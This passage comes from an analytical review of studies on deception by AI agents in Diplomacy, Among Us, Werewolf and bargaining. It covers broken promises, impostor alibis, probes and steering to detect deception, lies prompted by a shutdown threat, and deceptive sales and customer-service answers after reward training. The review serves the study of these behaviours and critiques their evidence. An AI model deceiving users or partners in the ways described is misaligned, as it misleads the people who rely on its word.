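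However, the diary entry describes messages that o3 had already sent. o3 may have meant them at the time, changed its plan, and then described them as a deliberate trick. A diary entry written before the messages were sent, containing a plan to mislead Germany, would be much better evidence.

Timing is also a problem in an example from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the paper that describes the software behind the project. Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played France. In autumn 1906, it told Italy to pull back two armies and offered "peace with a secure Italian boot" in return. It also said it would move a French army to Tuscany, next to Rome. Italy did everything France asked. In spring 1908, Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany threatened Italy and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. It then invaded.

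The paper calls this invasion planned, and an army in Tuscany would suit such a plan. But Kimi-K2 wrote the quoted entry three turns after the promise, so the entry doesn't show whether it was already planning the invasion when it made the promise. On this evidence, France broke a commitment, as CICERO did when it attacked Russia.

The software could produce better evidence. Between rounds of negotiation, each model has to summarise its agreements and write down "whether you intend to fulfil" them. If a model wrote after the first round that it would break an agreement, then repeated the promise to its partner in the second, that would be premeditated deception, provided the note reflected its real plan.

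### Why the reasoning may not be the reason

A language model writes its diary the same way it writes its messages, by producing text that fits what came before. A reader would expect scheming in a Diplomacy player's diary. The model may have moved its army because a supply centre was undefended, and written about betrayal because people write about the game that way. The diary could also leave out something that did affect the move. For reasons like these, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues regard written reasoning as a fragile basis for monitoring AI systems (*Telling FIBS*, 2026).

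Asking a model whether it will keep its agreements could also affect the answer, because the software's question might lead it to consider breaking its word when it had not before.

However, the diary has a practical use in these games. The instructions warn the model that it won't see the full negotiations when it chooses its orders, so it has to include what it needs in its summary. Researchers could test whether the stated intention affects those orders by changing "I will not honour the agreement with Italy" to "I will honour it" and running the same turn many times. If the attacks continued at the same rate, the note did not explain them. The software can replay a single turn up to 120 times, at about an eightieth of the cost of that many full games.

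Other researchers rely less on what models write unprompted. In *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026), models playing the game Mafia answer private questions after every public statement. They answer in copies of their conversations, so the questions don't influence the rest of the game. Each private answer therefore comes from the same point in the game as the public claim, but it is still only the model's own account. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what its players declare with what they later do, without using such accounts. This makes it difficult to distinguish a lie from a change of plan, as in the count of CICERO's broken promises.

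### Promises the models broke

Every's main claim is that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". Firstpost reports that o3 was the overwhelming winner over 15 games, while Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace. Every says they did so even when it meant certain defeat. But Every doesn't give a count of lies in these accounts, and o3 may have won by choosing better moves. "Learned" is also misleading, since nobody trained the models on the games.

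*Democratizing Diplomacy* reports a more controlled comparison. The tested model always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Each model played 20 games, which ended by the game year 1925. Its score combined how long it survived, how many supply centres it held and a bonus for winning early. The prompts instructed models to "expand aggressively" but did not require or forbid lying.

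The researchers also tracked France's promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in the messages, and another compared those promises with the next set of orders.

| Model | All promises broken | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 51.2% | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 40.6 |
| Mistral-Small | about 46% | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 31.1 |
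| Qwen3 | about 44% | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 35.4 or 31.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 39.5 |

The approximate totals combine the rate for each type of promise with how often the model made that type. The paper gives scores for two versions of Qwen3 but doesn't specify which one made the promises.

Models that broke more promises did not clearly score higher. Kimi-K2 broke the most and had the highest score, but Gemini broke the fewest and scored almost as well. The gap between their scores is well within the margin of error. Four models are also too few to establish a trend, and all date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

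Many of the broken promises were probably not betrayals. All four models broke most of their promises to support another player or join an attack, and kept most of their promises of neutrality. The paper suggests that the models understood which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that support is hard to carry out. The software listed the possible orders for a model's own units, but the model had to work out how to support another player's. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, which these models often did. Before the researchers improved its prompts, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time, which would break many promises of help without any plan to deceive.

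The promises of defence, mainly non-aggression pacts, are more revealing because a player usually has to attack someone to break one. Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of these and Gemini 18.9%. Both played under the same instructions, so the difference probably comes from the models, though it could still reflect how often they changed their plans. The judging is also imprecise. The first judge could count "Let's..." as a promise, and three versions of the judge agreed only moderately when tested on 50 messages.

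The paper doesn't give a figure for o3's broken promises, but its results don't fit Every's picture of a player that wins by deceiving. When players could send messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Without any communication, its lead grew to 3.1 points. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, but Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from talking. Either way, o3's advantage over Kimi-K2 did not depend on what it told the other players. However, these opponents were weak, and o3 may have relied more on deception against the stronger models in Every's games.

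In a separate experiment, the researchers had a model play a country that all the others considered an enemy, and told it to improve relations by one particular method, such as lying, reasoning or apologising sincerely. They ran 20 trials of each method. Lying and sincere apology both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies changed a hostile player's attitude only 11% of the time, and every target was a copy of Mistral-Small.

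### Impostors on a spaceship

A Diplomacy player has to take territory to win but doesn't have to lie about it. A commenter on the forum post *So Long Sucker*, about another game of alliances, points out that a player could offer deals that openly state the chance of betrayal. Among Us leaves much less room for honesty. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks on a spaceship, and a few are impostors, who kill crewmates and try to avoid discovery. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor.

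In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 text-only games with 18 models. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors. They told impostors to eliminate the crewmates and to choose their words carefully because everyone would vote on who the impostor was. They did not tell impostors to lie, though they did mention in the prompt that impostors could perform fake tasks. In one printed example, an impostor reasoned privately that it could use a task in the security room "as an alibi" while it looked for an isolated crewmate. The impostor made this plan to mislead before anyone had asked it a question, so the plan can't be an explanation invented afterwards.

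Each model received a "Deception Elo", a rating like those in chess. If an impostor has rating *I* and the crewmates average *C*, then:

expected chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400))

new rating = I + 32 × (result − expected chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 is expected to win 64% of the time against crewmates who average 1500, so it gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss.

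The rating formula doesn't depend on what the impostor said. An impostor that kills unseen and says little can earn the same rating as a skilled liar, so we can't tell from these ratings whether more deceptive models won more. Models with strong reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did much better than other models as impostors but no better as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI favours deception over its detection. The difference may also arise because the impostor's role rewards planning more than the crewmate's does.

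*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) examines the players' statements. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games with Llama 3.2, an older Meta model, in groups of four to eight. Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements into types. Vague or evasive statements made up 91.2% and falsehoods 2.2%. Their example of an evasive statement is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", which misleads without being a lie if it is true.

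The paper found no reliable link between any type of deception and winning. Evasion was more common in games with more ejections, which the paper interprets as a response to suspicion. But those games also tend to have more meetings, and therefore more statements of every kind.

### Deception inside the model

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to detect deception without relying on what the model wrote about its reasons. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained one probe on factual questions paired with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, then applied it to games played by Phi-4, a Microsoft model.

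The probe's AUROC was over 95%, even when its input included only the deceptive statement and not the reasoning before it. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 50%.

The probe may have recognised impostors rather than detected each deception. Another model labelled the cases, and its labels mostly matched whether the player was an impostor. Each player's instructions specify its role, so a probe could do well by identifying the role alone. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for such uninteresting reasons. Their probes also reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". A harder test would use only impostors and compare their true statements with their false ones.

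Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried to push impostors towards honesty by changing the model's activations, but the impostors either carried on as before or produced nonsense. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports better results with different methods. Steering only the impostors, played by Llama 3.3, cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with one method and to 20% with another. Neither method measurably reduced the model's general abilities, so the loss of deception probably caused the fall in win rate.

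This is the best evidence in these studies that deception helps a player win. It is consistent with Milkowski and Weninger, who compared games in which all the impostors were free to deceive. The steering experiment took much of that freedom away. However, an impostor pushed towards honesty may volunteer that it killed someone, which would lose the game even if lying were useless. Testing an impostor that kept its secrets but never said anything false would show how much the lies themselves contribute.

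### Werewolf and poker in Game Arena

In February 2026, Google DeepMind added Werewolf and poker to Game Arena, a public contest for AI models on the data-science platform Kaggle (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). The poker is two-player Texas hold'em, the form Libratus played, in which players may bluff but don't have to.

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and kill someone each night. By day, everyone talks and then votes on whom to remove. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a nine-player version in which anyone may claim a role, hide information or deliberately mislead the group. The werewolves have little choice but to deceive the others, because one that admitted its role would be voted out. Villagers with special powers may also want to hide them.

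The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings at the time. Their lead in chess, where both players see the whole board, suggests that general ability explains much of their success. A ranking based on results can't show whether they also bluffed or lied more than their rivals.

Language models may already hide a role better than people do. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared 35 games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, played by language models with games between humans, and found that the models playing the mafia were consistently harder to detect. This could be because the models in a game all speak in much the same style, which would make a mafia member harder to pick out by its speech, rather than because they told better lies.

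### Is the model only acting?

A language model playing an impostor may be no more deceptive than an actor playing Iago, since nobody calls the actor a liar for lying to Othello on stage.

The comparison fails because the actor playing Othello knows the script, whereas Gemini, in Every's game, had no information about o3's plan and acted as if the alliance were real. An undercover police officer is a better comparison, since the officer plays a part and still deceives the people who believe it. Park and colleagues similarly argue that a system can learn to play a deceptive role. None of the four definitions exempts deceivers who follow instructions.

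The objection is stronger when it is about where the deception comes from, because researchers using Among Us and Werewolf assign the model a role that can hardly succeed without deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that Among Us requires deception, but argue that it is a good proxy for situations where deception would help an agent reach its goals. That seems right about what a model can do, but the game is much weaker evidence of what the model would do if nobody gave it such a role.

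There is some evidence that a model's role affects how it behaves. Every found that DeepSeek R1 changed its personality depending on which country it played. The Claude models in Every's line-up, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reportedly stayed peaceful even when they were losing, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the stronger impostors in Among Us. The probe result also fits the objection. If a probe trained on a model that is pretending to be dishonest also works on impostors, playing an impostor may be much the same inside the model as pretending to be dishonest. But it could equally mean that pretending to lie and lying use the same internal processes, in which case calling it acting wouldn't make it less deceptive.

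The Diplomacy experiments are harder to dismiss, because the instructions assign each model a country and a goal but don't tell it to play a liar. The models have probably read about the game's reputation for treachery, which may still suggest that role to them. But under the same instructions, Kimi-K2 broke non-aggression promises far more often than Gemini, so the role can't fully explain the broken promises.

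The test for CICERO's North Sea promise, in which no message can change what the listener does, would also help show whether a model is playing a role or deceiving to win. Researchers could tell a model playing an impostor that the other players' votes are final, then ask it to speak. If it still invented alibis at the same rate, it would probably be playing a role. Researchers could run the same test on models that developers have trained further to win.

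## When training to win produces deception

The language models in these experiments were not trained to play the games, so their lies came from their prompts or from the human text they had learned from. Training to win is another possible source of lies, because it makes any behaviour that led to wins more frequent. It should favour lies only when they help a program win, and game theory has fairly definite results about when lying helps.

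### When lies pay

When only France and England are left in a game of Diplomacy, each can gain only what the other loses. On average, France's messages can't leave England worse off than silence would, because England can ignore them, and they can't leave France worse off, because France can write at random, without regard to its plans. Since a gain for one would be a loss for the other, neither gains. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show more generally that in every equilibrium of such a game, both players get the same average result as they would if the messages meant nothing. A program that reached equilibrium would have no reason to lie in messages, though it would still have reason to bluff in poker, where a bet changes the stakes.

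With seven players, two neighbours can both gain at a third's expense, so their interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such cases the better-informed player sorts the possibilities into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth lies in.

For example, suppose Germany knows how much help it needs against Russia, on a scale from 0 to 10, with every amount equally likely. France wants to send exactly what Germany needs, but Germany wants one unit more. France can't trust an exact figure, because Germany would exaggerate it. But Germany can credibly say "a little" if it needs less than 3 and "a lot" if it needs more. France then sends the average need in the range Germany reports, which is 1.5 or 6.5. If Germany needs exactly 3, it wants 4, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers the smaller amount when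 it needs less than 3 and the larger when it needs more, so it has no reason to lie. If Germany wanted 2.5 extra units or more, no such dividing line would exist and France would learn nothing from its messages.

Germany is vague in this equilibrium, but France draws the right conclusions on average. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) explains lies that succeed by adding players who reason imperfectly. In some leading cases of the model, the rational players exploit these players but are not fooled themselves. Crawford started from D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy. His slides, *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, give stylised payoffs for the Allies, and the Germans' payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

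| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

If both sides are fully rational, the Allies attack Calais two times in five, the Germans defend it three times in five, and the Allies average 0.2. Now suppose, more simply than in Crawford's model, that the Germans believe a feint at Calais with probability *c* and otherwise see through it and defend Normandy. By feinting and attacking Normandy, the Allies average:

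c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

This is more than 0.2 only if *c* is above 0.6. (With these payoffs, the opposite trick would work even better, since an undefended Calais is worth 2.)

So the effect of training should depend on whether the program's partner is also learning. When a program trains against copies of itself, the copies learn to discount its lies. But a program that trains against a fixed partner, as Facebook's bargaining program did, can keep using any lie that works.

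### Promises that players can remember

Repetition gives players another reason to be honest. Suppose France can gain *G* by breaking a promise now, but loses *L* in every later round because England stops cooperating. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be how much each round counts compared with the one before it, for instance because the game might end first. The future losses add up to:

δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL / (1 − δ)

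France does better by keeping its promise if this is at least *G*, which means:

δ ≥ G / (G + L)

If *G* is 3 and *L* is 1, the threshold is 0.75. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, France would lose 9 on average by betraying, so it keeps its word. If the chance is 60%, France would lose only 1.5, so it attacks.

Betrayals should therefore be more common late in a game. If France knows exactly when the game will end and weights all the remaining rounds equally, it attacks once fewer than three are left. DeepMind's most successful contract-breaking agent also tended to wait until late in the game. But if England can predict the attack, it will stop cooperating earlier, which leaves France less to lose by attacking earlier still. If the players are fully rational and know which round is last, this reasoning can prevent cooperation even in the first round.

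In anonymous play, France meets England once and no later partner knows what it did. *L* is then zero and the threshold rises to 1, so France breaks any promise it would gain from breaking. Vague promises also raise the threshold, because England may not recognise a breach. If it recognises only half of them, the average loss per round falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 3/3.5, or about 0.86. A program that doesn't connect its promises with later distrust also acts as though *L* were zero, and CICERO's planner came close to doing this. Training can correct this only if the training games include partners who remember broken promises.

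Some evidence suggests that memory affects language models too. In the sustainability game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, giving agents a memory of their neighbours hardly changed how often they misstated their next move. But it made direct betrayals rarer, though these were already only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. That roughly fits the theory, since a betrayal is what a neighbour is most likely to notice and punish.

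### Robots that competed for food

The clearest test of whether competition produces deception used simulated robots with very simple neural networks. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots at a time in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot gained points for time spent near food and lost points for time near poison. It could also shine a blue light that the others could see. Shining the light carried no penalty, but only eight of the ten robots could feed at once.

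The networks began with random settings. For 500 generations, the researchers copied the settings of successful robots into the next generation, with some mixing and random changes. They varied whether a group contained identical or unrelated robots, and whether they selected the best individuals or the best groups.

In three of the four combinations, the robots evolved useful signals, and their groups did better than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. When the robots were unrelated and selected individually, they instead tended to shine their lights far from the food, and their groups did worse than those without lights. Even so, these robots were still attracted to blue light in 17 of 20 repetitions. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random, which made the light brightest near the food, where robots gathered. Robots therefore evolved to follow the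 light, and could then use it to mislead each other.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) supported the first part of this explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They forced some robots to flash at random, and these evolved to follow blue light. When flashing could also evolve, the robots became less likely to flash near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never flashed there, although 11.2% still did more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots responded less to it. A robot therefore lost less by flashing near food, and the pressure to stop weakened.

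Staying dark near food is concealment. Flashing elsewhere is closer to deception on Fallis and Lewis's account, because it draws rivals to the wrong place and that benefit explains why the behaviour spreads. These robots had no humans to copy or instructions to follow. Deception emerged when each robot's success counted separately and its rivals were unrelated. The food and scoring were the same in every version, so the goal of finding food was not enough to produce deception by itself.

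### Winning over customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

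The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and original models' messages equally.

| Task and model | Win rate over original | Misleading before training | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
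| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading claims increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

The increases are less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is a change from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen. The summary also pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that the audience preferred the trained model's pitches 56.3% of the time, not that sales increased.

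Success and deception did not always increase together. When Qwen learned only from winning sales pitches, its win rate barely moved, but its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. El and Zou found that people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the descriptions were more appealing, but not that false claims made them so.

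Any further training can change how often a model invents details, so a useful control would be to train one copy on randomly chosen messages and another on messages the audience rejected. If misleading claims rose as much in these copies, the reward for popularity would not be the cause.

### Training language models on wins and losses

The best evidence on social games comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They first trained a small Qwen model to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. They then trained it on three hidden-role games, including Werewolf, rewarding it only for winning and penalising it for unreadable moves. The model always played against copies of Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model. Another language model labelled the speeches, using each player's private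 information to separate deliberate falsehoods from mistakes.

The table shows the model's results when it played the hidden side, such as the werewolves, in six games, including three it had not trained on. The last three rows come from a separate test outside the games.

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 rounds of reward | After 240 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
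| Wins against an unfamiliar opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Speeches accusing a player it knew was innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Speeches stating a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Outside test: outright falsehood | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| Outside test: partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Outside test: truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |

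The reward for winning changed how the model deceived. The model made fewer false statements about facts of the game, which other players might check, and more accusations that nothing in the game's record could disprove. In one example, a spy called a loyal player's behaviour "very suspicious". Detection affects promises in a similar way, since a lie is less risky if nobody can prove that it is a lie.

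The results against the unfamiliar opponent, a newer Qwen model, also fit the theory. When the trained model played the majority side, whose task is to find the hidden players, its wins against that opponent rose from 40.8% after imitation to 57.2% after 180 rounds. Its wins on the hidden side didn't rise. He and colleagues suggest that the deception had adapted to Gemma. Their model always trained against the same listener, so it could learn what that listener believed without becoming better at deceiving others.

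Training on wins doesn't always teach a model to play well, let alone to deceive. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for winning six social deduction games and got unstable results. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 but fell to 0.38 by the end. They argue that a single result at the end of a long conversation gives the model little information about which statements helped. Models improved more reliably when the researchers rewarded a specific skill, such as working out who was on which team. The study by He and colleagues began with imitation and compared eight versions of each game with the same starting roles, which may have made the wins easier to learn from.

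*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that deception emerged in bargaining when training rewarded agents only for the value of their deals, even though it also penalised them for moving too far from the original model. When one model learned to play both buyer and seller, it settled on one-sided deals that left the two sides worse off in total than before training, much as the robots' false signals left their groups with less food.

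### Penalising deception

Developers can also include honesty in the reward. Economists have studied the same idea in people, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines the cases between lying without penalty and being unable to lie. Penalizing lies during training puts a program somewhere between those two extremes.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested such a penalty on a model that tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The deception scores below use the same belief-based measure as their bargaining test.

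| Version of Llama 8B | Task reward | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-trained | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained to maximise reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the strongest penalty method | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The penalty cut deception by more than three quarters and task reward by about a quarter, compared with the standard version. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the lost reward as no significant sacrifice, which seems generous. But honesty may not explain all of the loss, because a version trained only to maximise its reward also scored 0.40. Their attempt to train for success evidently failed, so the experiment can't show how much reward a successful seller would lose by being honest. Training on filtered dialogues looks like a better compromise, since it reduced deception by about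 half with almost no loss of reward.

Simply asking for honesty was less reliable. A larger Llama model with a prompt to be truthful still had a deception score of 0.75.

### Separating reward, imitation and instruction

Researchers can measure the effect of instructions by changing only the prompt. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, the agents' stated intentions didn't match their next action 44% of the time when the prompt gave no permission to lie, and 65% of the time when it did. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), permission made GPT-5's bids more deceptive without helping it win. So an instruction can produce lies that training to win would not reinforce.

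A prompt can also encourage lying without mentioning lies. *Lying to Win* (2026) describes a game of 20 Questions in which the prompt threatened the model with shutdown. The threat led to deception rates of 42% in a Qwen model and about 27% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no deception in GPT-4o. The threat didn't change the models' training, so their different responses must come from what each had learned before. This kind of experiment can't separate the effect of human lies in a model's training text from the effect of the rewards its developers gave it.

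A test for deception must also check that the model knows the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this in customer service, where a company's interests can conflict with a customer's. It first tests whether the model knows what the customer is entitled to, then compares dialogues where the model has only an incentive to lie with dialogues where it is told to lie. The amount of deception from the incentive alone varied widely across 18 models.

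Imitation is easiest to rule out in systems that have never seen human behaviour, such as the robots, Libratus and DeepNash. But a program can't learn English without learning from people, some of whom lie, so researchers studying language models can only vary how much dishonest dialogue a model sees, or compare the same model before and after a particular stage of training.

Abdulhai and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, testing a large Llama model before and after instruction training. Its deception score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 when it was selling a house, but fell from 0.52 to 0.33 when it was giving nutrition advice. Imitating human text can't explain these changes by itself. But the earlier version may have misled fewer buyers just because it was bad at selling.

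To isolate the effect of the reward, an experiment could train two copies of a model with the same prompt and the same earlier training. Other players would read the first copy's messages before acting and the second copy's messages afterwards. The second copy's messages couldn't affect who wins, so the reward wouldn't favour lies. If lying increased only in the first copy, the effect of lies on other players would explain the increase. A larger experiment could also vary whether the models had learned from dialogues with the lies removed and whether their prompts permitted lying, which would require eight versions to cover every combination.

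No study here does all of this. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, because it tested the same model before training, after imitation and after reward, with the games' rules unchanged. The results suggest that the sources interact. The model accused innocent players before any training and did so slightly more after imitation. It did so much more once it was rewarded only for winning, so the reward mostly strengthened a tactic the model already had.

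### Does deception spread beyond games?

Pluribus and DeepNash produce only bets or moves, so they can't bluff outside their games. A language model that learns to bluff in Werewolf could also deceive a customer, because the same network answers the customer's questions.

The outside test by He and colleagues is the most direct evidence. In 290 conversations, the model played an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product. As in the games, it told fewer outright falsehoods but more partial lies, which conceal or evade the truth. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly after imitation. The model's style of deception therefore seems to have carried over, but there is no clear sign that winning at games made it less truthful overall.

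Whether that is an improvement depends on what customers come to believe. A vague answer may leave them uncertain where a falsehood would have misled them, but it can also be harder to challenge. The test classifies answers but doesn't measure customers' beliefs. It also covers only one training run of a small model, and another language model plays the customer and judges the answers.

Other results suggest that skill at deception transfers less easily than style. The model's advantage on the hidden side disappeared against an unfamiliar opponent, and training didn't significantly improve its rating in a separate set of bluffing games.

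*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) finds that narrow training on bad examples can make a model dishonest in other situations, even when only 1% of the training examples are bad. The models weren't playing games, though, and they learned from examples of misconduct rather than from winning. Dishonesty of this kind may therefore be a greater risk for a model trained on transcripts of successful liars than for one rewarded for winning.

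A model may also become better at lying without lying more often, and a test that only counts lies would miss the change. In the customer service study, training that graded models on their deception made their lies more successful but did not increase how often they lied when they had an incentive.
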